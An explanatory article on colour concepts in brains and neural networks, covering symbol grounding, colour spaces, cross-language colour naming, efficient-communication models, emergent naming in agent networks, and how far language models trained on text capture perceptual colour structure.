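# Colour concepts in brains and neural networks, and whether wiring reveals their meaning

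## What does it take for a colour word to mean something?

Colour concepts are the categories, such as red, orange and blue, into which people sort the colours they see. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists use them to study how a system that learns, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, comes to have inner states that mean something. Colour suits this purpose because researchers can measure how alike two colours look, and because some learners pick up colour words without seeing colours, including people blind from birth and language models (the networks behind chatbots) trained only on text. Neuroscientists have begun to map the connections of whole small brains, and engineers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, so it is now a practical question whether such a map would reveal what a system's concepts are about.

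Suppose an engineer has a complete diagram of a network that uses the word "red" correctly. The network completes "ripe tomatoes are" with "red", and it ranks red closer to orange than to green. The diagram shows every unit and the strength of every connection, but it has no labels, and code numbers replace the input and output words. The engineer can calculate the output for any input, and she may find that code 2266 behaves much like code 10912 and less like code 5176. She does not yet know that 2266 is a colour word, or which colour it names. She also does not know whether anything inside the network is about that colour, or whether only the people who read its output interpret it that way. Whether red looks like anything to the network is a further question.

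### The dictionary and the room

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

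The comparison has two versions. Harnad thought the task difficult but not hopeless for a learner who already speaks another language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using a first language and what they know of the world. He thought it impossible for a learner with no first language. The engineer with the diagram is in the easier position, because she sees colours, speaks English and can test guesses about what each code number stands for. A network trained only on text is closer to the learner with no first language. Whether the engineer can decode a system is therefore a separate question from whether the system's states mean anything to the system itself, and she might succeed even if they don't.

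Harnad took his problem from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify Chinese characters by shape alone and specify which ones to hand back when others come in. The people outside recognise the writing he receives as a story and questions about it, and what he hands back as answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of it. A computer running the same program does no more than he does, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

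In one reply that Searle considered, which is close to the engineer's diagram, the program copies the firing at every synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by replacing the characters with water pipes. Each pipe connection corresponds to one synapse, the man in the room opens and shuts valves according to the rules, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because a copy of the formal pattern of firing leaves out whatever causal powers let a brain produce understanding. The argument is only as strong as that judgement, and someone who thinks the whole arrangement understands Chinese can reject it. Searle also imagined the man memorising the entire system and still understanding nothing, but this relies on the same judgement.

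Searle's Chinese room and Harnad's Chinese dictionary raise different questions, though textbooks often merge them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, puts the dictionary inside the room. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), keeps the two apart. Searle asked about understanding, and he aimed his argument at every kind of program, including neural networks. Harnad asked the narrower question of how a symbol comes to be about something. He aimed his argument only at systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem had a solution.

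Harnad's solution was to tie some words to perception. He began with two abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things are the same and how far they differ, and they can identify, which means naming the category a thing belongs to. Discrimination needs only an inner copy of the pattern that reaches the senses, an "iconic representation". Two slightly different reds yield slightly different copies. Identification needs more, because the copies shade into one another and nothing in them marks where red stops and orange begins. He therefore proposed a "categorical representation", a filter that keeps only the features that separate members of a category from the things one might confuse with them. A neural network could learn the filter from examples, with feedback on the right name. Words grounded in this way could then be combined. Someone who can recognise horses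 and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how many words would need this treatment in four English dictionaries. They drew each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define. A word is learnable from a starting set if every word in its definition is either in the set or learnable from it. A starting set therefore makes the whole dictionary learnable exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. The smallest such sets had 373 and 452 words for two learners' dictionaries, and about 1,400 and 1,100 for the much larger *Merriam-Webster* and *WordNet*, which is between 1 and 2 per cent of the words counted. The figures are approximate because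 the team ignored word order and used only the first meaning of each word.

The graph determines how many words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary but not which ones, because each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets. It is an extra premise that some of these words should be words for sensations. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues introduce it with the example of ochre, writing that a person has to see the colour to know what "ochre" refers to. But if "horse with stripes" is enough to pick out a zebra, then "between red and yellow" should be enough to pick out orange for someone who knows red and yellow, and "a brownish yellow" should do much the same for ochre. The description may fail to convey how the colour looks, but that is different from failing to convey which colour the word names.

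### Relations, reference and appearance

People arguing about meaning often mix up three questions that have separate answers. The first is how "red" relates to other colour words. For example, it is closer to "orange" than to "green", and nothing is red and green all over. The second is which things in the world "red" refers to. The third is what red looks like.

Relations alone determine the meaning of some words. jacktlab's blog post *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem* gives the example of the rook in chess. Anyone who knows how a rook moves and where it starts knows everything "rook" means, even if the players use a thumbtack as the piece. But a reader who knows no Chinese could not tell that the Chinese word for "dog" refers to dogs, even from a complete list of the Chinese sentences that contain it. Much of the disagreement about whether a language model's colour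 words refer to colours is about whether "red" is more like "rook" or more like "dog".

Coelho Mollo and Millière found five senses of "grounding" in use, some of which correspond to these questions. Relational grounding connects a word to other words, referential grounding connects it to things in the world, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor states inside the same system. The other two senses concern how speakers reach a shared understanding and how a program looks up stored facts. They argue that Harnad's problem is about referential grounding, and that his own solution misses it. Tying the word "red" to a visual state connects one inner state to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the visual state about red things. Harnad had part of an answer, since he described the link from object to sensory state as purely causal. But he also granted that an inner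 copy of an object no more means that object than a camera's image does. He ultimately relied on behaviour, arguing that a system's symbols have fixed meanings if it can discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. He admitted that meeting this test didn't guarantee that "subjective meaning" had been captured.

A sensory link does not settle how anything looks either. A fruit-sorting machine with a light sensor may send red apples down one chute and green apples down another without fail. Its "red" signal then has some connection to red things but almost no relations to other colours, and few people would suppose that red looks like anything to the machine. Philosophers have also long asked whether two people could use every colour word in the same way and still see the colours differently.

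### How researchers describe colours

Human colour vision starts with three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells in the retina that serve daylight vision. They are called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. A single cone cannot distinguish a dim light at the wavelength it responds to best from a bright light at another, so information about colour comes from comparing cones. Some cells further along the pathway compare L with M, and others compare S with L and M together.

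The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering had also proposed opponent pairs, but his were red against green and yellow against blue, chosen because no colour looks both reddish and greenish. The early opponent cells do not match these pairs, as *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* recounts, and researchers still disagree about which part of the brain represents a pure red or a pure yellow. These cells are therefore not red detectors, though their place in the diagram might suggest they are.

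Three numbers are enough to describe how a colour looks for most purposes. Hue distinguishes red from yellow or blue. Lightness runs from black to white. Saturation is roughly how far a colour is from grey, and the related term chroma means colourfulness relative to the brightness of a white surface in the same light. The American painter Albert Munsell arranged painted samples in even steps along scales of this kind, and experimenters still use Munsell chips to show people in different places the same colours.

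CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, turns the same idea into coordinates. L* gives lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Hue is then the angle around the grey axis and chroma the distance from it. The difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance:

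ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

On a standard computer screen, pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), a typical orange at (75, 24, 79) and pure green at (88, −86, 83). The distance from red to orange is about 61, and from red to green about 170. These distances match perceived differences only roughly. They are most accurate for small differences and noticeably inaccurate among the blues.

### Wiring, activations and embeddings

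An artificial neural network consists of units that pass numbers to one another through connections. The number a unit holds at a given moment is its activation. Each connection has a number called a weight. A unit typically multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative.

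Suppose a unit has two inputs, with a weight of +1 from an L cone and −1 from an M cone. If the L cone is at 0.8 and the M cone at 0.3, the unit's activation is 0.5. If a different light puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is −0.2 and the activation is zero. The activation changes with the input, but the weights stay the same. They are part of the wiring, the lasting pattern of which units connect to which and how strongly. In a brain, the synapses, which a connectome maps, correspond to the weights, and the firing of the cells at a particular moment corresponds to the activations. Without the labels "L cone" and "M cone", the engineer's diagram shows a unit that subtracts one input from another, and the same wiring could be used to compare two microphones.

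A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. It uses the tokens so far to estimate how probable each possible next token is. Training sets the model's weights by comparing these estimates with the tokens that actually came next and adjusting the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable in their contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that words that occur in similar contexts end up close together in the space. The model permanently stores the starting embedding of "red". As it processes a sentence, it combines this embedding with information from the earlier words, so "red" in "a glass of red" and "red" in "a company in the red" start from the same list of numbers but produce different activations later in the processing.

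### Comparing one set of colours with another

Researchers compare CIELAB coordinates, embeddings and patterns of firing in the visual cortex by how each spaces out the same colours, because the three can't be compared directly. For each, they make a similarity matrix, a table that gives the similarity of every pair of colours.

In the classic human example, from 1954, the psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate the similarity of every pair among 14 colours, from 0 (none) to 4 (identical). *Ekman data set* (2024), from the statistics package smacof, records that he averaged the ratings and divided by four, which puts every similarity between 0 and 1. A standard next step is to place the colours on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. An exercise on the political-science site Voteview lists coordinates from such a map. They give the following distances between four of the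 colours, where a larger number means that two colours look less alike.

| | Blue (445 nm) | Green (504 nm) | Yellow-green (555 nm) | Yellow (584 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Green | 1.54 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Yellow-green | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Yellow | 1.81 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0 |

The table is symmetrical, so four colours give only six separate numbers. To compare it with a table from another source, one lines up the six pairs and asks whether they come in the same order. This is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The physical wavelengths of the four lights can serve as the other source:

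| Pair | Distance on the map (rank) | Gap in wavelength (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Green, yellow-green | 0.61 (1) | 51 nm (2) |
| Yellow-green, yellow | 0.90 (2) | 29 nm (1) |
| Green, yellow | 1.39 (3) | 80 nm (4) |
| Blue, green | 1.54 (4) | 59 nm (3) |
| Blue, yellow-green | 1.80 (5) | 110 nm (5) |
| Blue, yellow | 1.81 (6) | 139 nm (6) |

The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.89. This is weak evidence, because four colours allow only 24 ways of shuffling the labels, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The fit with wavelength is also better because the table doesn't include both ends of the spectrum. Violet and deep red are at opposite ends but look more alike than violet and green do, so including both would make the fit much worse. All 14 of Ekman's colours give 91 pairs and about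 87 billion possible shufflings, so a high correlation is much harder to get by chance.

For a network or a brain region, the procedure starts with an extra step. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes treating the activity of each unit or cell as one coordinate, so that the response to a colour is a point in a space with one dimension per unit or cell. The distance between two such points, or one minus the correlation between the two patterns, goes into the table. Because researchers compare tables, they don't have to work out which cell in a brain corresponds to which unit in a model.

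The method can also show how the information is arranged, not just whether it is there. Kriegeskorte and Kievit cite brain-imaging work by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger on two areas of the human visual cortex. Colours produced distinguishable patterns of response in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, but the arrangement of those patterns did not match the arrangement of colours as people perceive them. The patterns in V4, a later area, did match it.

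All of this assumes that the researcher already knows which colour each row represents. She showed the person and the network the same blue and labelled its row "blue" in both tables. If she removes the labels from Ekman's four colours, the six distances between them stay the same. They still show that one colour is far from the other three, but not that it is blue.

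## How are colour concepts related to one another?

A similarity matrix without labels still contains the shape that its colours form together, and multidimensional scaling is the standard way to draw that shape. In its commonest version, a computer places one point per colour at random on a plane and measures the distances between the points. It then checks whether the pairs that people rated most alike are the closest together, shifts the points slightly to improve the match, and repeats this until no small shift helps. Statisticians call the remaining mismatch the stress:

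stress = √[Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²]

Each d is the distance between two points on the map. The d̂ values are as close to the d values as they can be while following the order of the ratings. The sums run over all pairs, and a stress of 0 means that the distances on the map follow the order of the ratings exactly. Rotating or flipping the map doesn't change the distances, so its orientation is arbitrary.

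### The hue circle

The researcher chooses how many dimensions the map has. One is too few for Ekman's 14 colours, because violet and red, at opposite ends of the spectrum, were rated more similar (0.16) than violet and yellow (0.02). In two dimensions, the row of colours can bend to bring its ends closer together. Ekman had explained the ratings with five factors, roughly violet, blue, green, yellow and red. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard applied multidimensional scaling to the same ratings, and the points formed an almost closed ring in the order of the spectrum. Newton had drawn the colours in a circle more than 250 years earlier. Shepard's ring was independent evidence for that circle, because the observers had only rated pairs and nothing in the method favours a circle. Purples, which no single wavelength can produce, belong in the gap in the ring.

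Even these ratings do not fit a circle with evenly spaced hues. Yellow-green and yellow, 29 nanometres apart, scored only 0.33, while two reds 23 nanometres apart scored 0.76. The circle also leaves out lightness and saturation, because Ekman chose lights that differed mainly in hue. Brown is roughly a dark orange and pink a pale red, so a hue circle puts brown in the same place as orange and pink in the same place as red.

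Adding the two missing dimensions gives an uneven solid. When researchers plot the strongest available version of each colour in CIELAB, yellows and reds bulge outwards and blues and greens form hollows (Jraissati and Douven, 2017, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*). These bulges and hollows matter for where the boundaries between a language's colour words fall.

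### How words divide the space

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that all languages draw their main colour words from the same 11 categories: white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. A "basic" term had to be in general use and could not name a kind of another colour, as "scarlet" names a kind of red. They also proposed that languages add these terms in a fairly fixed order. A language with two terms separates dark from light. The third term is for red, the next two are for green and yellow, and the sixth is for blue.

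Their evidence was thin. They had naming data from 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrialised societies. Kay and Regier (2003) concede in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that for most of the languages the researchers tested only one speaker, who also spoke English, in the San Francisco Bay area. To remedy this, fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed 330 Munsell chips, one at a time, to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, in the places where they lived. The set had 320 chips covering 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and ten chips ranging from black to white.

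Relativists, who hold that colour categories are largely local conventions, could point to languages that do not fit Berlin and Kay's scheme. Most of the surveyed languages have a single word that covers both green and blue. Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has a colour boundary within what English speakers call green. Berinmo speakers also told remembered colours apart better across that boundary than across the English one between green and blue, while English speakers did better across the English boundary.

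Kay and his colleague Terry Regier answered with a statistical test. They reduced each colour word to the average position of the chips it named, and added up the distances from each word to its nearest counterpart in every other language. They then rotated each language's words together around the grey axis by a random angle and calculated the sum again. This keeps the spacing of words within a language and scrambles only the agreement between languages. The words were more tightly clustered in the real data than in any of 1,000 scrambled versions. The clusters also lay close to the words in Berlin and Kay's sample, which came mostly from industrialised societies. But one cluster fell between English green and blue, probably because so many languages use one word for both.

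The result rules out the view that languages can put their colour words anywhere, but it allows large differences in where they draw the boundaries. In *Color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2007) criticise relativists for conflating the question of whether naming is mostly convention with the question of whether people who name colours differently also think about them differently. They conclude that naming in Berinmo follows universal tendencies, but that differences in naming are still associated with differences in cognition. The dispute is now mostly about what causes the tendencies.

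It has also become harder to treat a language as having one set of colour concepts. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* reports that the survey's 2,367 speakers fall into three to six groups, each with its own naming system. These systems recur in unrelated languages worldwide, and speakers of the same language often use different ones. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, the average speaker could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles. Even so, *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that 74 per cent of the groups of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell within one of the proposed universal categories. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, suspects that the tiles' uneven saturation produced some of this pattern. The World Color Survey tested only the most saturated chips,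 so it can't show how speakers of its 110 languages name duller colours.

### Are colour categories convex?

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories occupy convex regions of a similarity space, in which more similar things lie closer together. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A word that covered red and yellow but not the oranges between them would not name a convex region. One reason to expect convexity is that people may assign each colour to the category with the nearest prototype, or best example. The border between two categories is then the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, and regions bounded this way are always convex.

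In 2009, the linguist Gerhard Jäger used the World Color Survey to test whether colour categories are convex. He first filtered out variation that speakers did not share, so his finding that the categories were very nearly convex in CIELAB applies more to the common pattern than to each person's use of words. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It draws the smallest convex region around all the colours that people called by a given name, then calculates what share of that region the name covers. A perfectly convex vocabulary scores 1, but English speakers scored 0.32. The data came from a game in which the speaker had to single out one of three colours, so people probably stretched their words to suit the alternatives, and a few stretched uses can greatly enlarge the region.

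Convexity does not settle the argument between universalists and relativists, even if colour categories are exactly convex. Relativists had already accepted the weaker rule that a category cannot cover unconnected patches of colour. Rotating all of a language's colour categories together around the grey axis also leaves every convex region convex, so convexity cannot explain why the clusters lie where they do.

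### Well-formed partitions

Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal offered an explanation in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007). They proposed that a good set of categories puts similar colours together and dissimilar colours apart, and that the lumps in colour space make some sets better than others. For two chips at a CIELAB distance d, they defined similarity as

sim = exp(−0.001 × d²)

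Chips 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and chips 30 units apart have a similarity of 0.41. At 61 units, the distance between the screen red and orange given earlier, similarity is 0.02. The well-formedness of a set of categories is a sum over all pairs of chips. Each pair in the same category adds its similarity, and each pair in different categories adds one minus its similarity. Two reds 10 units apart therefore add 0.90 if they share a category and 0.10 if they don't. Separating the red and the orange gives a higher score than grouping them, because it adds 0.98 instead of 0.02.

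There are too many ways to divide 330 chips to try them all, so the team had a computer start from a random division, move one chip at a time to whichever category raised the score most, and stop when no move helped. They kept the best of 20 runs. The best divisions into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled real languages with those numbers of terms. Most surveyed languages also scored higher than they did when their categories were rotated by any amount around the hue columns of the chip array.

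Jraissati and Douven reproduced these results and then looked for the best division into 11 categories, the number that Berlin and Kay's theory gives for English and French. The highest-scoring division had no category for red, which it split between a dark purple and an orange, and it had separate categories for cyan and teal. The actual French division scored lower than 841 of 1,000 random divisions and lower than ten of its own rotations, whereas 13 of the 15 surveyed languages with six terms scored highest unrotated. Jraissati and Douven suggest that contact between cultures, common ancestry and practical needs have more influence on larger vocabularies. The score also nearly always rises when a category is added, so it is useful for comparing two six-word vocabularies but doesn't explain why a language has six words rather than seven.

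### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, supplied such a reason by putting a price on words. They imagined a speaker who has a colour in mind and says one word, and a listener who uses the word to work out the colour. A good vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

F = I(M;W) − βI(W;U)

| Symbol | What it stands for |
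|---|---|
| U | The colour being talked about, out of all the chips |
| M | The speaker's meaning, which is a spread of probability over colours because she is not certain of the exact shade |
| W | The word she says |
| I(M;W) | Complexity: how many bits of information the word carries about her meaning |
| I(W;U) | Accuracy: how many bits the word carries about the colour |
| β | How much a bit of accuracy is worth, measured in bits of complexity |

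Two more ingredients fix these quantities. One is p(m), how often speakers need to convey each meaning. The other is q(w|m), the probability that a speaker with meaning m says word w, and this is the vocabulary itself. Complexity is then

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂[q(w|m) / q(w)]

where q(w) is how often the word comes up overall and the sum runs over all meanings and words. Accuracy has the same form, with colours in place of meanings. The team gave each meaning the shape of a bell curve in CIELAB, centred on the chip and with a standard deviation of 8 units. They assumed an ideal listener, who hears a word and averages the meanings it could express, weighted by their probability. Raising I(W;U) is then the same as bringing the listener's interpretation closer to what the speaker meant.

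Suppose, for example, that there are only four colours, red, orange, green and blue, and that speakers need to name each equally often. A speaker who sees red is 90 per cent sure it is red and gives orange a 10 per cent chance. For a speaker who sees orange, these probabilities are reversed. Green and blue are related in the same way. A two-word vocabulary has "warm" for red and orange and "cool" for green and blue. Each word picks out one of two equally likely halves, so the vocabulary's complexity is 1 bit. Hearing the word cuts the possible colours from four to two, so the accuracy is also 1 bit.

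A three-word vocabulary replaces "warm" with "red" and "orange". Speakers use each of these a quarter of the time and the remaining word half of the time, which gives a complexity of 1.5 bits. Accuracy rises only to 1.27 bits, because the speaker is sometimes unsure whether she has seen red or orange. The third vocabulary in the table has the same three words, but speakers swap "red" and "orange" 10 per cent of the time.

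| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F at β = 1.5 | F at β = 1.8 | F at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 1.00 | 1.00 | **−0.50** | −0.80 | −2.00 |
| Three words, sharp | 1.50 | 1.27 | −0.40 | −0.78 | **−2.30** |
| Three words, loose | 1.27 | 1.16 | −0.47 | **−0.82** | −2.21 |

The lowest F in each column marks the best vocabulary. Of the three compared, the two-word vocabulary is best when accuracy is given little weight, and the one with three sharply bounded words is best when accuracy is given a lot of weight. In between, the best is the vocabulary whose speakers don't fully agree on where red ends. If β is 1 or less, a single word for everything is best, because a word cannot carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning.

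Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity and found every surveyed language close to that limit. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, which weights accuracy only slightly above simplicity. They also rotated each vocabulary through the other 39 hue positions, and 93 per cent of the languages did better than all their rotated versions. Raising β gradually makes the ideal vocabulary split into more categories, roughly in Berlin and Kay's order. A new category starts as a faint tendency before it becomes the main category for any chip, much as "blue" is only weakly established in some of the surveyed languages. The biggest mismatch is that the model adds yellow first, whereas the surveyed languages with the fewest words have black, white and red but no dominant yellow.

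The fit depends a good deal on p(m), how often people need to refer to each colour, which the team estimated from the naming data. They guarded against circularity by testing on languages left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that people need all colours equally often, the predicted vocabularies were about twice as far from the real ones on their main measure. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), who applied a similar analysis to words for relatives in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, also object to assuming an ideal listener and the same needs in every culture.

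An efficient colour vocabulary is not necessarily human-like. Artificial vocabularies with soft-edged categories placed at random in colour space are often closer to the limit of efficiency than real languages are, and some look nothing like any known language. Something in how people learn and pass on words must favour the human-like vocabularies among the efficient ones.

### Agents that develop colour words

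In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (2005), Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme simulated populations of software agents that learned colour categories. Each agent received colours as CIELAB coordinates and had to find a category that fitted one colour and none of the others on display, adding or adjusting categories when it failed. Agents that only did this learned to tell colours apart, but each ended up with different categories. In another version, the agents also played a naming game, in which one agent named a colour and another had to point to it. They then adjusted both their words and their categories according to whether the game had succeeded. This communication made the agents' categories converge within a population, but separate populations still arrived at different systems.

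Later agents came closer to human naming. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of ordinary neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game with no human words to copy. The networks developed trade-offs between accuracy and complexity very similar to those of human languages. This efficiency depended on the networks having to send discrete symbols, like words, rather than continuous signals. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour categories do not depend on specific features of human biology. But the networks received their colours in CIELAB, a colour space designed around human judgements, so their input already reflected how humans perceive colour.

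Transmission between generations may also be needed to explain human colour vocabularies. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier had neural networks learn the previous generation's words and use them to communicate. Together, these processes produced vocabularies that were both efficient and similar to human ones, more clearly than either did alone.

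Zhang and colleagues began with human words instead. They trained a speaker network and a listener network on about 12,400 colour names from the three-colour game, then had the two play the game together and rewarded them for success. In some runs the speaker played with up to 30 listeners in turn, and in some the team had repeated the rarer colour words during the first stage of training. The last column of the table gives the average distance, in CIELAB units, between the networks' typical colour for a word and people's typical colour for it.

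| | Correct choices | Colour words used | Convexity | Distance from human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from people | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| After games with one listener | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| After games with 30 listeners, rare words repeated | 92% | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| People | | 49 | 0.32 | |

A speaker with one partner could settle into private conventions, and its categories became scattered. Having many partners made the categories more compact, and Zhang and colleagues judge the version with 30 listeners and repeated rare words the most human-like overall. Even in that version, the words did not return to their human meanings. A typical word had moved by more than half the distance between screen red and orange, although the listeners still chose the right colour 92 per cent of the time. Without the repetition of rare words, adding listeners moved the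 words even further from human use, to 49 units. The game rewarded the networks for agreeing with each other, but not for continuing to use "green" for the colours that people call green.

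## How much of this organisation do language models learn from text?

Unlike the agents in the naming games, a language model trained only on text receives no CIELAB coordinates, so any similarity between its representations of "red" and "orange" must come from patterns in what people write. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured how closely three language models' representations of colour words match the colours' arrangement in CIELAB.

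The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa learn by guessing hidden words from the words on either side, and ELECTRA learns by detecting which words have been replaced. The colours came from an earlier survey in which 51 American English speakers gave a one-word name to each of 330 Munsell chips. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common names, which included "turquoise" and "maroon" as well as the basic terms. They represented each name's colour by the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name. They tried three ways of getting the name's embedding, using the word alone, the word in random sentences from the web, and the word in simple made-up sentences saying, for example, that a skirt is red.

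### Two measures, two answers

Eighteen words give 153 pairs, and Abdou and colleagues compared the two similarity matrices with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Take any two pairs of colours, such as red–orange and blue–brown, and ask whether the model and CIELAB agree on which pair is more alike. If they agree on C of these comparisons and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

At the best layer of each model, τ was between 0.13 and 0.33, which means agreement on 57 to 67 per cent of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the top score of 0.33 came from RoBERTa given the word alone, and the average over all layers in that set-up was close to zero. BERT was more consistent across layers when given whole sentences, with averages of about 0.2. The agreement came from broad groupings. In both BERT and CIELAB, for instance,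 violet is close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the finer order within such groups did not match.

The second measure gave scores of around 0.75. It used the 330 chips instead of the 18 words, and the team gave each chip the average embedding of the names people had used for it. They trained a linear map on most of the chips to predict L*, a* and b*, and tested it on the rest. The map multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The score is the share of the variation in CIELAB coordinates that the map predicted, minus the share it predicted after the team shuffled the coordinates among the chips.

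Part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.75 arises because a similarity matrix uses the whole embedding, which also reflects how common a word is, its grammar and its set phrases. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words with many fixed uses, as in "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted CIELAB less well. A trained map can ignore these other influences, and it needed only thirty or forty of BERT's 1,024 dimensions to reach nearly its full score.

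The map also uses information from the people who named the chips. Suppose a model stores red as (1, 0, 0), orange as (0, 1, 0) and green as (0, 0, 1). All three pairs are equally far apart, so the similarity matrix contains no information about colour. A linear map can still send the three words to the screen colours given earlier, (53, 80, 67), (75, 24, 79) and (88, −86, 83). A chip that half the speakers called red and half called orange has the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the map puts it at (64, 52, 73), halfway between the two. This prediction may well be good, but the speakers supplied the information that the chip lies between red and orange.

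The same thing can happen with 18 words in 1,024 dimensions, because a linear map can send 18 independent embeddings to any 18 points. Shuffling the coordinates does not reveal this problem, since it also breaks the link between a chip's colour and what people called it. Much simpler embeddings, built from counts of neighbouring words, scored 0.70 to 0.72 on this measure, nearly as high as BERT, which is consistent with this problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which ran a similar comparison with 20 colour words, avoided the linear map because it "distorts distances and easily overfits with only 20 samples". The lower figures are therefore the better guide to how the models themselves arranged colours in 2021. They show a real but weak correspondence that improved with model size, from a τ of 0.08 in the smallest BERT to 0.24 in the largest.

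### Asking a model for similarity ratings

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked models to judge colours, as Ekman had asked people, instead of analysing the models' embeddings. They converted the wavelengths of Ekman's 14 colours to the codes that web pages use and asked three of OpenAI's models to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. The prompt included three of the human ratings as examples. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.84, and multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings produced a hue circle. The correlations for the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were both above 0.6.

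These are ordinary correlations, which tend to be higher than Kendall's τ. For data that follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the change of scale explains some of the improvement on the 2021 result. The models were also much larger. And asking a model about colour similarity lets it respond to colour alone, whereas comparing embeddings also includes everything else the words have in common.

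Ekman's table has been in textbooks and statistics packages for decades, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data. Marjieh and colleagues could not rule this out for colour, but they also collected new ratings of musical pitch, which could not have been in any model's training data, and GPT-4's correlation with those ratings was 0.92. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that the lead came from better training on text.

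### What a hexadecimal code gives away

The colour codes are a more serious problem. A hexadecimal code such as #FFA500, an orange, consists of three pairs of symbols that give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 00 (none) to FF (255, the maximum). Consider the six strongest screen colours:

| Colour | Code | Amounts that differ from red's | Distance from red |
|---|---|---|---|
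| Red | #FF0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | #FFFF00 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | #00FF00 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cyan | #00FFFF | 3 | 1.73 |
| Blue | #0000FF | 2 | 1.41 |
| Magenta | #FF00FF | 1 | 1 |

The distances are straight lines between the three amounts, with a full amount counting as 1. From red, they rise to cyan and then fall, and starting from any of the other five colours gives the same rise and fall. A map of these distances is a closed ring in hue order, which anyone could draw without knowing how any colour looks. A hue circle from a model trained on such codes may therefore show only that the model has decoded three numbers.

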